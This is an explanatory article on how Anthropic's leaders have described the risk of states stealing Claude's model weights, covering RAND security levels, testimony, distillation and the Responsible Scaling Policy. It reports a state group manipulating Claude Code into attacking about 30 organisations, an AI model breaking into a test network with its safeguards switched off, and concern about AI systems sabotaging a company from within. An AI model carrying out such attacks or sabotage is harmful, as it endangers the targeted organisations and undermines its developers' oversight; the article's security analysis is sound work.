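# How Anthropic's leaders describe the risk of nation-state theft of model weights

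## What is model-weight theft, and why did Anthropic raise it in the Senate?

Anthropic is a San Francisco AI company that develops Claude, a family of large language models. Since 2023 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and other staff have warned publicly that outsiders could steal the files that contain these models, and Amodei has conceded that a determined state would succeed. Copying a trained AI model from its developer's computers without authorisation is usually called model-weight theft. The developer still has the model afterwards but loses control over who uses it and for what.

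Amodei raised model-weight theft before the US Senate on 25 July 2023, in testimony mainly about the risk of biological weapons. What a thief would get helps explain why he raised it there.

### What a copied file gives a thief

A large language model consists of billions of numbers, called weights. Training adjusts them a little at a time until the model predicts text well. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, puts the size of a frontier model (one of the most capable of its day) in the terabytes, small enough to fit on a few ordinary hard drives.

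Nearly all the money goes into producing the weights. RAND cites estimates of $78 million to train OpenAI's GPT-4 and almost $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Running a trained model costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes), according to RAND's 2024 figure. A thief avoids the cost of training and doesn't have to collect training data or repeat the research. The thief still needs chips, engineers who can get a model of that size running across many of them, and the model's architecture, which is the plan of how the weights fit together, but little else. RAND thinks an attacker might be able to work out the architecture from the weights themselves.

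Ordinary customers don't have access to the weights. They send questions to the company's servers, where the company can watch for abuse and close accounts. Someone who steals the weights can run the model without that oversight. The model's own refusals offer little protection either, because they are largely built into the weights, which the thief can alter. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda for the field, an adversary who holds the weights could remove the safeguards and distribute an unrestricted version.

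As of December 2025 there was no confirmed, publicly documented case of weight theft, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. However, many of the national security experts who spoke to RAND said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. As for leaks, RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the best models of its time leaked permanently. It cites Meta's language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

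### Other ways a model's abilities can spread

The simplest way for outsiders to get a model's weights is for the developer to publish them. After such an open-weight release, anyone can download, run and alter the model, just as a thief could with stolen weights. But a developer can test a model before publishing it and hold it back if it is dangerous, whereas a thief takes whichever model is best.

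A rival can also learn a developer's algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or better. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a later RAND study (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), compares their value with that of weights. Weights are usable at once, while a method can improve every model its new owner trains from then on, provided that owner has the chips, data and engineers to train models. The study's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a technique that uses people's ratings to make a model more helpful. A spy who had obtained it before publication would not have had a working chatbot, but would have had an advantage in building each new one. Secrets are also harder to guard than weights. A security team has some chance of noticing terabytes leaving a network, but participants in the study's workshop pointed out that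 an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could slip out in a chat at a party.

Distillation means training one model on another model's answers, which requires no break-in. Developers routinely do it to their own models to make smaller, cheaper versions, but competitors can also do it through customer accounts. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The copy gains some of the original's abilities but does not contain its weights. Developers can also limit distillation while it is happening. In *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data harvested by around 90 to 99%.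 They have no equivalent remedy once a weight file has been stolen. RAND includes distillation in its list of attacks on weights because the aim is to mimic the model, but "theft" here means copying the file.

### Which attackers the RAND levels are meant to stop

How hard a file is to steal depends on the attacker. RAND's 2024 study offers a five-step scale for this, which people in the field now use as shorthand. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, listed 38 ways of getting at weights, estimated which kinds of attacker could manage each one, and set out the defences needed against each kind of attacker.

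| Level | Attacker it should stop | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Hobbyist hackers, untargeted mass attacks |
| SL2 | Professionals making an opportunistic or moderate effort | Skilled individuals, capable groups on low-priority jobs |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Famous criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading cyber institutions | Many intelligence agencies and state-sponsored groups |
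| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | The handful of operations such a state cares about most |

The same government can appear in two rows. RAND estimates that the top cyber powers can each run SL4 operations more than a hundred times a year, while SL5 covers the few operations they prioritize most. So a claim to be safe "against state actors" means little unless the speaker says how much the state wants the weights. SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, people with legitimate access who steal the weights or help others steal them. RAND lists them among the biggest risks to a company that has stopped at SL2.

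RAND calls for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. At SL5, weights not in use for customers are also kept on a network with no outside connection. The wording of the definitions is more tentative at the top level: an SL4 system "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed" to. In 2024 RAND judged that SL5 could not yet be achieved, and suggested that the missing defences might take about five years to develop and put in place. Its experts disagreed widely about the upper levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state operation.

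Work on the top level has continued. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026), for example, draws on American government rules for intelligence facilities and radio-shielded rooms. In *Security*, an undated talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker guessed that most frontier laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4, but acknowledged that nobody states such things publicly.

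### Amodei's written testimony

RAND published the scale in 2024. A year earlier, Amodei testified before the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Anthropic had launched Claude 2 that month, and the previous Friday the White House had announced voluntary safety commitments from seven AI companies, including Anthropic.

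In the *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), Amodei began with the speed of progress. He wrote that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and algorithmic efficiency was roughly doubling every year. Multiplied together, those rates come to between a sixfold and a twentyfold increase a year. He concluded that Congress should make policy for the AI that would exist in two or three years.

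Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could help with biological attacks by supplying the specialised knowledge that an attacker cannot find on Google or in textbooks. The models of 2023 could fill in some of the steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating two to three years ahead, Amodei saw a substantial risk that models would fill in all of them unless developers put guardrails in place. The senators had to take much of this on trust, because he described the findings only at "a very coarse level of detail" and offered private briefings for the rest.

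Anthropic had trained its model to be less willing to answer dangerous questions and had built systems to catch people who asked them, but these measures only restrain people who use the model through Anthropic. Amodei wrote that even if responsible developers did everything right, bad actors could build their own AI from scratch, steal one from a company's servers, or repurpose an open-source model if a powerful enough one became available. He did not estimate how likely any of these was.

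His first recommendation was therefore that the United States must secure the AI supply chain, both to keep its lead and to keep the technology away from bad actors. He described the chain as running from chip-making machines, through chips, to trained AI systems, which were "vulnerable to 'export' through cybertheft or uncontrolled release". The word "export" is apt because refusing to sell a country advanced chips achieves little if it can copy the AI systems trained on them, though Amodei did not make that argument explicitly. His wording also groups theft with deliberate open-weight release as ways of losing control of a model.

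He said Anthropic and other frontier developers "should have to comply with stringent cybersecurity standards" in how they stored their systems, but he did not say what the standards should contain or which attackers they should stop. He added that Anthropic had shared its views on best practice with the government and other laboratories and was "moving to implement these practices", which implies that it had not finished doing so in July 2023.

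The American lead also mattered to Amodei because he wanted mandatory safety testing, which he accepted might slow AI development substantially. He argued that a secure supply chain would give the country enough of a lead to impose such rules without falling behind. Theft would use up that lead, since a rival with the weights gets the result of the work without doing it. *AI Security Priorities* states that a key adversary who stole weights could wipe out years of technological advantage. Amodei had also defended building powerful AI by arguing that giving it up would hand its power to "adversaries who do not share our values". He did not address an awkward problem with this defense, which is that a company building frontier models to keep ahead of adversaries also creates the file they would most like to copy.

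He did not single out states as thieves in the written text. He called the people who might steal a model "bad actors", a term broad enough to include a terrorist or a foreign intelligence service. He described "adversaries" as competitors who would gain if America stopped building AI.

### What the senators asked about theft, China and open models

Amodei was more specific when he spoke. According to the transcript in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, picked up the phrase "supply chain" and asked where most AI chips are made. Amodei answered with a list of bottlenecks that ended in finished models sitting on a server, which "in theory, could be stolen". Hawley was more interested in chips, and after Amodei mentioned the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, Hawley asked whether the United States should limit or ban components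 made in China.

Amodei said he did not know a great deal about this, and suggested thinking "in the other direction", about American products ending up in the wrong places. Anthropic had published a blog post on the subject that day. He said a company might spend millions of dollars, and one day perhaps billions, training a system, and would not want "some state actor or criminal or rogue organization" to steal it and use it irresponsibly. He mentioned states only briefly and did not name a country.

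Hawley did not return to the theft of models. He next asked what a successful Chinese invasion of Taiwan would do to AI production. Amodei agreed that a very large share of chips passed through Taiwan. Russell said that the world would be in huge trouble, but that he understood there were plans to sabotage TSMC's plants before China could take them over. Amodei then stressed that new American chip plants might take five to seven years, while the dangerous applications he feared might take only two to three. For Hawley, securing the supply chain meant depending less on China for inputs.

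China came up again when Richard Blumenthal, the Democratic chairman, asked who America's closest competitors were. Russell put Britain first and thought people had slightly overstated the Chinese threat. He said Chinese developers had mostly built "copycat systems" well short of those from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though their government had declared its aim of leading the world and was probably investing more public money than the US government. If this assessment of mid-2023 was right, theft was more of a worry, because a well-funded state that is behind has the most to gain from a stolen model. Nobody at the hearing made that point or asked whether China could take the weights. The press release from Blumenthal's office, *Blumenthal Questions Anthropic CEO & Academic Leaders*, does not mention theft either, though it covers only his questions.

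Open models got a much fuller discussion. Blumenthal recalled that he and Hawley had written to Meta about LLaMA, the language model whose first version had leaked. Bengio had already warned that someone could retune a published model for, say, online trolling at a tiny fraction of the $100 million it might cost to train. He wanted governments to stop further releases of large pretrained models.

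Amodei said the risks from the open models released so far were "relatively limited", and he was not sure he objected to those models. But he was concerned about where the trend would lead once frontier models could help with biology, which he told the senators to expect in 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024. A company that runs a model on its own servers can monitor how people use it, cut off a user or change what the model is willing to do. After an uncontrolled release, he said, "It's entirely out of your hands." He was talking about companies that publish their weights, but a company whose weights are stolen loses the same control over the stolen copy.

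## Could a state steal Anthropic's weights, according to its leaders?

In August 2023, soon after the Senate hearing, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked Amodei in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough* whether Anthropic's current security could stop a dedicated state from getting the weights of Claude 2. No senator had asked him this. Amodei said it depended on how dedicated the state was. If stealing the weights were a state's top priority, he said, "No. They would succeed."

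That answer covers only the worst case, which RAND would label SL5 the following year. Amodei thought Anthropic's measures would stop most attacks, including those of a less determined state, but were not yet enough to stop a "super determined" one. He said that some of the missing protection might need new research. He also said that Anthropic's security was very good for a company of about 150 people, though that is little reassurance, since intelligence agencies don't adjust their effort to a company's size.

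Patel wondered whether ordinary tech-company security might be good enough, since Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, still had its bitcoin. Amodei replied that thieves may quietly use what they steal, so there may be many attacks nobody hears about. He pointed to the recent hack of senior US officials' email accounts, which Microsoft hosted, and concluded that when something is valuable enough, someone steals it. One example doesn't prove much, but Microsoft had far more experience of state hackers than Anthropic did. Amodei added that some of the most expensive attacks involve physically entering a data centre or intercepting data on its way out.

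### Why Amodei expected a spy

Patel also asked how Anthropic had kept its model designs from leaking. Anthropic had found ways to make training more efficient, which it called compute multipliers because they have the same effect as extra computing power. In the previous few months, it had started telling employees about a multiplier only if they needed to know about it. Very few people could therefore leak all the multipliers, though more could leak one. Amodei compared this approach to how intelligence services and resistance cells compartmentalize information, and encouraged other AI companies to do the same.

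He said he could "guarantee" that a company of 1,000 where everyone knew every secret had a leaker and a spy. He offered no evidence, but the chance of employing a spy does rise with the size of the workforce. Suppose, for illustration, that one hire in 200 works for a foreign government. A company of 150 would then have about an even chance of employing at least one spy, and a company of 1,000 would have a 99% chance. Compartmentalization limits what each spy can take, though it does not change those odds.

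Dividing knowledge among staff also protects secret methods better than it protects weights, because anyone who copies the weights has the whole model. For the weights, Amodei mentioned a "two key system", a form of two-party control in which nobody gets access without a second person's approval. This makes theft harder for a lone insider, but it does less against a hacker who takes over the computers that enforce the rule.

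### The cost test

Amodei said Anthropic's goal was to make a successful attack on the company cost more than training a model of one's own. A thief who cared only about price would then have no reason to steal. Amodei said his head of security liked to ask how much a successful attack would cost. The head of security was Jason Clinton, who had led Chrome infrastructure security at Google and joined Anthropic in April 2023 as its first chief information security officer, according to Databricks' *Jason Clinton*.

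Amodei didn't attach figures to the test, but rough ones can be inferred from other parts of the interview. Patel guessed that the leading models of the day had cost about $100 million to train, and Amodei accepted the order of magnitude. Anthropic would pass the test for such a model if a successful attack cost more than $100 million. Patel also asked about the $10 billion training runs he expected in two to three years, for which an attack would have to cost more than $10 billion, a hundred times as much. Amodei said in August 2023 that Anthropic was "not there yet", which implies that he thought an attacker could get the weights for less than roughly $100 million.

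The threshold falls further as a model ages, so the newest model is the hardest to protect. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, a public interview in March 2025, Amodei said that the cost of producing a given level of AI falls about fourfold a year. At that rate, a rival could match a $100 million model for $25 million after one year and about $6 million after two.

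Amodei conceded that passing the test "doesn't guarantee things". Training a frontier model takes talent as well as money, so a state without the right engineers might steal one even if theft cost more than training. So might a state that cannot buy enough chips, though Amodei did not mention chips here. But a state that gets caught faces diplomatic consequences, and a major operation takes up "very sparse resources" that the state could have used against another target.

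### What a $168 break-in does to the test

Amodei described this test before AI models could carry out a sophisticated break-in by themselves. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes trials on Zero Energy, a simulated company network. The institute had hardened the network and planted no vulnerabilities, so a model had to find its own way in. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, at a median cost of $168. The quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026).

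The $168 figure is about 600,000 times smaller than the $100 million threshold, but the two measure different things. The institute had switched off the model's cyber safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the model extra access at the start. Zero Energy was also not a copy of Anthropic's network. A real thief would have to get terabytes out unnoticed and might need a person inside the company.

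Even so, the result makes cost a weaker measure of safety. Suppose Anthropic's defences are so much better that only one attempt in 100,000 succeeds. At $168 an attempt, an attacker would expect to spend about $17 million on computing before succeeding, still well below the cost of training even a 2023 model. Detection would then protect Anthropic more than cost would, because the many failed attempts should alert its security team and give it time to respond.

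An attacker would also need a model that is as capable as GPT-6.2 Astra but lacks its safeguards. Converge Digest's *Anthropic* (2026) reports a June 2026 warning from Clinton, by then deputy security chief, that advanced cyber capabilities could reach open-weight models within seven to ten months, which would be between January and April 2027. A state could get there sooner by stealing a frontier model and removing its safeguards, which would make the next theft easier.

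### What Anthropic's leaders said next

In late 2023, Clinton said in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights* that he probably spent almost half his time thinking about "protecting that one file", meaning the model's weights. His main aim was to keep powerful technology from spreading to the wrong people, which he said concerned Anthropic much more than the file's value as intellectual property. He listed opportunistic criminals, terrorist groups and well-resourced states as possible thieves, but did not say which of them Anthropic could stop. He predicted that within a year or two companies would have to patch their software every day, because attackers would find flaws far more easily.

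In February 2025 Jordan Schneider, host of the podcast ChinaTalk, reminded Amodei of his 2023 admission and asked what it meant for America's lead in AI. Amodei didn't dispute the admission. He thought the United States could hope for a lead of about two years at most, and could spend some of that time making its own systems safe. He said that keeping states from stealing the most powerful models for that long would be "quite challenging" but possible. It would require help from American counterintelligence, he said, and using the models for cyber defence, which they would get better at.

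Schneider was sceptical about the government's part in this, noting that Chinese hackers had got into the emails of Gina Raimondo, the former commerce secretary, and could listen to American phone calls. Amodei's published reply did not address that objection. He answered a second question, about how much know-how a thief would need, saying that running a stolen model was "not that difficult". Using it to develop the next model would be substantially harder, he said, because its makers had optimised it for their own computers.

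He was also more modest about Anthropic's defences than in 2023, when he thought they would hold against a less determined state. He now described the company's security as strong but "relatively ordinary" for a tech company. The next level was meant to stop strong non-state thieves, and only the levels above that were meant to stop states. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, since a company may be able to resist attackers it has not promised to stop, but the later one gives little support to his 2023 remark about less determined states.

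At the Council on Foreign Relations a month later, Amodei spoke mostly about secrets and chips. He listed industrial espionage third among his security proposals for the new administration, after export controls on chips and government testing of models. He said some algorithmic secrets were worth $100 million and consisted of "a few lines of code". He was sure that people were trying to steal them, "and they may be succeeding". This went further than his warning about spies in 2023, because it suggested theft might already be under way. He didn't describe an incident, and the remark was about algorithmic secrets, so it is not evidence that anyone has taken Claude's weights.

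The cost test works poorly for secrets of this kind, because persuading one employee to talk could cost far less than $100 million. Amodei asked for more government help defending companies against such espionage, but he considered export controls the most important policy for American national security in any field.

### Chips take over in Congress

Jack Clark, Anthropic's co-founder and head of policy, testified before a House committee on competition with China in June 2025. In *Testimony of Jack Clark* (2025), he put chip controls first among his recommendations and did not discuss theft from AI companies. He also asked for "appropriate export restrictions on certain model weights". Such restrictions would bind a company that wanted to send its weights abroad, but they would not stop a thief.

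Clark told the committee that "This all runs through compute", meaning computing power, according to the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party's *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025). The other two witnesses, not Clark, brought up stealing, though neither was talking specifically about model weights. Thomas Mahnken, who runs a defence think tank, warned against letting China "poach our innovations and steal our data". Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network complained that the Chinese military could freely buy, steal or download American technology.

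In written questions after the hearing, Representative Haley Stevens noted that Clark had argued for controls on both chips and model weights, and asked which loopholes were most urgent. In *Questions for the Record*, Clark (2025) argued against selling China the H20, an Nvidia chip, and warned about smuggling, including a $390 million scheme based in Singapore, but did not mention weights.

In December 2025, Tarun Chhabra, Anthropic's head of national security, told a Senate subcommittee that the one point to take away was that chips and chipmaking tools were the "single most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up (Chhabra, 2025, *Statement for the Record*). He said the best American-designed chips were about four times as capable as China's best, and that production was probably about a hundred times larger. He also accused Chinese laboratories of using distillation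 to extract trade secrets from American companies, but he did not mention stolen weights.

Chhabra did discuss state hackers, but as users of Claude. In September 2025 Anthropic had detected a campaign in which a Chinese state-sponsored group manipulated Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into attacking about 30 organisations. He said the AI carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work by itself. Chhabra used the case to argue for better AI in cyber defence, and did not add that a group able to do this might also come after Anthropic's own files.

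### Distillation in 2026

Anthropic's main accusations of 2026 concerned distillation. In February it named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, and warned that a distilled copy was unlikely to keep the original's safeguards and that foreign laboratories could use the copied abilities in military and surveillance systems. People have much the same fears about stolen weights.

In September, Anthropic again accused Chinese competitors of trying to extract Claude's capabilities, according to Vicens and Baptista's *Anthropic disrupts bioweapons research efforts, Russian hacking, Chinese Claude misuse* (2026). ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports seven laboratories and attributes 151 million exchanges to one operation by Alibaba, more than nine times the total Anthropic had reported for three laboratories in February.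 The attackers also used stolen credit cards and illegally obtained access keys. One distillation case involved a model from Anthropic's most capable classes, Fable and Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

In May, between those two rounds of accusations, Anthropic published *2028* (2026), a paper on competition with China. According to the paper, Chinese laboratories stay close to the frontier because they gain access to American chips through smuggling and foreign data centres, and to American models chiefly through distillation, which Anthropic calls "systematic industrial espionage". Anthropic argued that democracies might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if policymakers cut off both kinds of access.

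The paper does not discuss the theft of weights, which is a gap in its argument. In its optimistic scenario, American laboratories release much stronger models in 2028, and China has nothing similar until 2029 or 2030. A state that stole one of those models could use it as soon as it got the weights running. Amodei had recognised this in February 2025, when he treated preventing theft as part of holding a two-year lead. The paper comes closest to the subject when it describes a scenario in which American defenders use AI to make intellectual property more secure.

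### Did the emphasis move, and did anyone take back the admission?

| Date | Statement | Main subjects | On states stealing weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aug 2023 | Amodei to Patel | Weights, secrets | A state would succeed if it made theft its top priority |
| Late 2023 | Clinton to VentureBeat | Weights | States are a threat; no estimate of success |
| Feb 2025 | Amodei to Schneider | Chips, weights, distillation | Two years of protection is possible, with help |
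| Mar 2025 | Amodei at the Council on Foreign Relations | Chips, secrets | Espionage warning concerns secrets |
| June and Sept 2025 | Clark to Congress | Chips, legal export of weights | Not discussed in his written evidence |
| Dec 2025 | Chhabra to the Senate | Chips, distillation | Not discussed |
| May 2026 | Anthropic on 2028 | Chips, distillation | Not discussed |

Anthropic's leaders came to put less emphasis on the theft of weights. It had worried Amodei and Clinton in 2023, but Clark and Chhabra left it out of their written evidence to Congress. Distillation is the newer concern. Chips were already part of Amodei's case to the Senate in July 2023, so the emphasis did not simply move from weights to chips.

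None of them explained the change, so the reasons have to be inferred. Amodei gave Schneider one argument that would justify it, which is that someone who obtains a trained model has that one model, whereas someone with enough chips can "make model after model". A thief also needs chips to use a stolen model widely. So a government that expects to lose some weights has more reason to restrict chips.

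The choice of audience probably mattered too. Congress can tighten export controls, while stealing weights is already a crime, and Chhabra's phrase was the most significant *controllable* factor. Distillation is also easier to accuse someone of because it leaves a record in Anthropic's customer accounts, whereas a competent weight thief might leave nothing that Anthropic could publish. Another, less flattering explanation is that controls on chips and distillation hold back Anthropic's competitors, while dwelling on theft draws attention to its own weaknesses. It is unclear from these statements how much each reason counted, but silence about weight theft is poor evidence that the danger had shrunk.

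Anthropic's leaders do not withdraw the 2023 admission in any of the later statements. Amodei came closest to revising it when he said that two years of protection was possible. But that was a conditional hope about future defences, whereas in 2023 he was describing the security Anthropic already had. He does not say in any of these statements that Anthropic could now stop a state that made stealing its weights a top priority.

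## What has Anthropic promised, and which attackers do the promises leave out?

Anthropic published the blog post *Frontier Model Security* (2023) on the day Amodei testified to the Senate, and he mentioned it in his testimony. Its main recommendation was two-party control over every system that AI companies use to develop, train, host and run frontier models. Nobody would have permanent access, and each approval would require a business reason and last for a limited time.

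Anthropic also recommended that AI companies follow two existing standards for secure software, the Secure Software Development Framework and Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts. A company that follows both has a chain of custody for its models, a record that ties a model in use back to the company that developed it. This record helps people check where a model came from but does little to stop a spy from copying it.

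Finally, Anthropic wanted governments to treat advanced AI as something like "critical infrastructure", so that companies and agencies would share information about well-resourced hackers, as banks already do. Governments could start by requiring both practices of the AI companies and cloud providers they buy from. Anthropic was still implementing its own recommendations, and it did not promise to stop any particular attacker.

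### The Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic made firmer commitments in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), a voluntary policy that ties safeguards to what a model can do. If a model reaches a certain level of dangerous ability, or Anthropic can't rule out that it has, stronger protections must be in place. Anthropic calls these sets of protections AI Safety Levels (ASLs). According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by GovAI, Anthropic promised in the first version to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place in time.

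Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, released in October 2024, replaced detailed lists of ASL-3 controls with a description of the result they should achieve and clarified which attackers they should stop, according to the changelog in version 3.4 (2026). Anthropic also dropped a promise to protect ASL-2 models, those under its baseline protections, against distillation, because it judged that they were not yet dangerous enough to need it. Sixteen months later, it publicly accused three Chinese laboratories of distilling Claude.

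By May 2025, version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the ASL-3 Security Standard for any model that could either significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction or fully automate the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Under that standard, Anthropic had to be "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights". If it could not meet the standard, it would use temporary measures, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network, and would delete the weights if those measures failed. It would also pause the training of any model at least as capable until the standard was in place.

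Those are serious penalties for a company to impose on itself, but the protection they provide depends on the meaning of "most", which Anthropic defined by listing attackers.

| Kind of attacker | Covered by ASL-3 | Left out |
|---|---|---|
| States | Programmes that use broad, untargeted techniques | Programmes that target Anthropic specifically, for example with novel attacks or by compromising an insider |
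| Criminals, terrorists and activists | Hacktivists, criminal hackers, organised cybercrime, terrorist organisations | About ten non-state groups with state-level resources or backing that can build novel attacks on unknown software flaws |
| Companies | Corporate espionage teams | None listed |
| Insiders | Employees without access to systems that process the weights | Employees who have such access or can request it, and anyone a state has compromised |

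Anthropic has promised to withstand a government's hackers when they send the same phishing email to thousands of companies, but not when they design an attack specifically for Anthropic. A state that wants Claude's weights would presumably design such an attack. The exclusion is also broader than Amodei's 2023 admission, which concerned only a state that made the theft its top priority.

Anthropic said it left these states out because further tests should confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. This is plausible for weapons, because a state with its own weapons scientists gains little from a model that can help an undergraduate. But a state could use the weights for more than weapons development. Amodei had told the Senate that theft of AI systems threatened America's lead, and such theft could do that even if the thief needed no help with weapons.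 A state could also pass the weights on to a group that does need that help.

Anthropic reserved protection against states for a later level, ASL-4, the minimum it would require for any model that could dramatically speed up AI development. It never specified ASL-4 in detail. *The Checklist*, an essay on what succeeding at AI safety will involve, sets the standard as stopping all but the most sophisticated state attacks. One commenter replied that this standard was too low because such a model would be so attractive to steal.

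### The May 2025 footnote on insiders

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, about a week before Anthropic activated ASL-3 with Claude Opus 4. It changed only a footnote. Anthropic had previously excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". It now excluded any insider who was either sophisticated or state-compromised. Anthropic (2026) calls this "a minor revision" on its page of policy updates.

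Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access, not skill. An engineer who can request an hour's access to the systems that process weights is "sophisticated", while a recruiter with no route to those systems is "basic", even if the recruiter is a skilled hacker. Anthropic promised to stop basic insiders, who would first have to break in, but made no promise about sophisticated ones, who are best placed to copy the weights. RAND's SL3 is meant to stop insiders, so Anthropic's ASL-3 commitment is weaker on this point than the RAND level with the same number.

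Anthropic gave a separate reason for each of the two abilities that trigger the standard. For weapons, it worried about many people using a model without safeguards, and thought a universal jailbreak (a way of phrasing requests that reliably defeats the safeguards) was more likely to allow this than theft. Few employees could steal the weights, so employees added little to the risk. For automated research, it worried about an AI system sabotaging the company from within, which generally doesn't require theft.

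The second reason is convincing within its limits, but the first is weaker. A small number of possible thieves makes theft less likely, but only one needs to post the weights online for everyone to have a model without safeguards. Unlike a jailbreak, which Anthropic can patch, such a leak can't be undone. The first reason is also hard to reconcile with Amodei's guarantee in 2023 that a company of 1,000 has a spy.

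Given the timing, Anthropic may have changed the wording because it could not have met the old version, but the company has not said so, and the evidence doesn't settle it.

### What Anthropic built

*Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes Anthropic's new defences. Anthropic had not established that Claude Opus 4 needed them, but adopted them as a precaution because it could not rule out that it did. The company had added more than 100 security controls, and 5.2% of its employees worked on security or related jobs, near the bottom of the 5 to 10% range it had expected to need.

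Two-party control, which Anthropic had recommended in 2023, now applied to the weights. An employee who wanted access also had to use a physical security key, and the permission expired automatically. These controls made theft harder for the insiders the footnote had excluded, so Anthropic was doing more to guard against them than it had promised. Company laptops ran only approved software, and some changes to sensitive code needed extra reviews. Anthropic's October 2024 plans also included fake model weights to catch intruders and sweeps of its premises for listening devices.

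The most unusual measure was a limit on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. It works because the weights are a very large file. If they take up one terabyte, a thief could move them out in about 17 minutes at one gigabyte a second, but would need about 12 days at one megabyte a second. The security team would have those 12 days to notice the odd flow of data and block it, even if the thief had already got past every other defence.

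A limit like this has to apply to all outgoing connections combined. If each connection had its own limit of one megabyte a second, a thief using ten of them would need only 28 hours. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying the weights out on a hard drive. Anthropic called its version preliminary and expected the limits to become low enough "over time" to make undetected theft very difficult, which implies that they weren't yet low enough in May 2025. It was also still working to reduce the exceptions and bypasses to its controls.

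### Do a cloud provider's staff count as insiders?

Anthropic runs Claude partly on other companies' computers, which led to an online dispute over whether it was breaking its own policy. Critics argued that staff at a cloud provider could take the weights from machines their employer controls. Some providers also develop competing models, and Anthropic had promised to stop attackers including corporate espionage teams. The critics concluded that Anthropic was in breach if it could not stop such a team inside a provider.

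Anthropic's side replied that this threat was out of scope. One employee, while stressing that the decision belonged to others, thought the standard does cover a partner's staff who can physically reach the machines but have no authorised access to the weights, and that Anthropic was well protected against them. The employee added that Anthropic would still treat a theft by an out-of-scope attacker as a security incident.

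The policy's wording partly supports both sides. Anthropic attached the footnote on insiders to the phrase "internal employees", which does not naturally describe another company's staff. But it defined sophisticated insiders by their access to systems that process weights, and some of a provider's staff may well have such access. The policy also required Anthropic to document how models on a partner's systems would meet the same criteria. Anthropic's May 2025 report listed the controls that partners must have, including protection against insiders, audit logs and approval by several people.

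Outsiders can't check whether those controls would hold against a provider's most privileged staff, so the charge of a breach remains unproven. But if the exclusion extends to other companies' staff, Anthropic's promise covers less than a reader of its list of attackers would expect.

### Version 3.0 turns a promise into a recommendation

Before Anthropic rewrote its *Responsible Scaling Policy* in February 2026, it promised to keep the risk from its own models acceptable whatever other companies did. In version 3.0, Anthropic argued that this promise could backfire, because if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The new policy therefore separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry but "cannot commit to following" alone.

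Anthropic put protection against states among the recommendations, which apply once AI could help well-resourced teams develop new biological or chemical weapons, or could automate the work of large research teams. For automated research, a developer should make a strong argument that stealing weights would not make even a group backed by a leading state significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic thought this would probably require security "roughly in line with RAND SL4".

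Anthropic's own plan for automated research contains no such level. It consists of research projects on extreme security, closer monitoring of its internal AI work, tests of its models and safeguards, and published risk reports. Version 2.2 would have required protection against states for a model that dramatically accelerated AI development, while version 3.0 requires Anthropic to work on the problem and report on it if a model has a similar ability.

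Anthropic recommends SL4, which is one step below the level meant to stop a top state's highest-priority attacks. A developer could follow that advice and still lose its weights to the attacker Amodei described in 2023.

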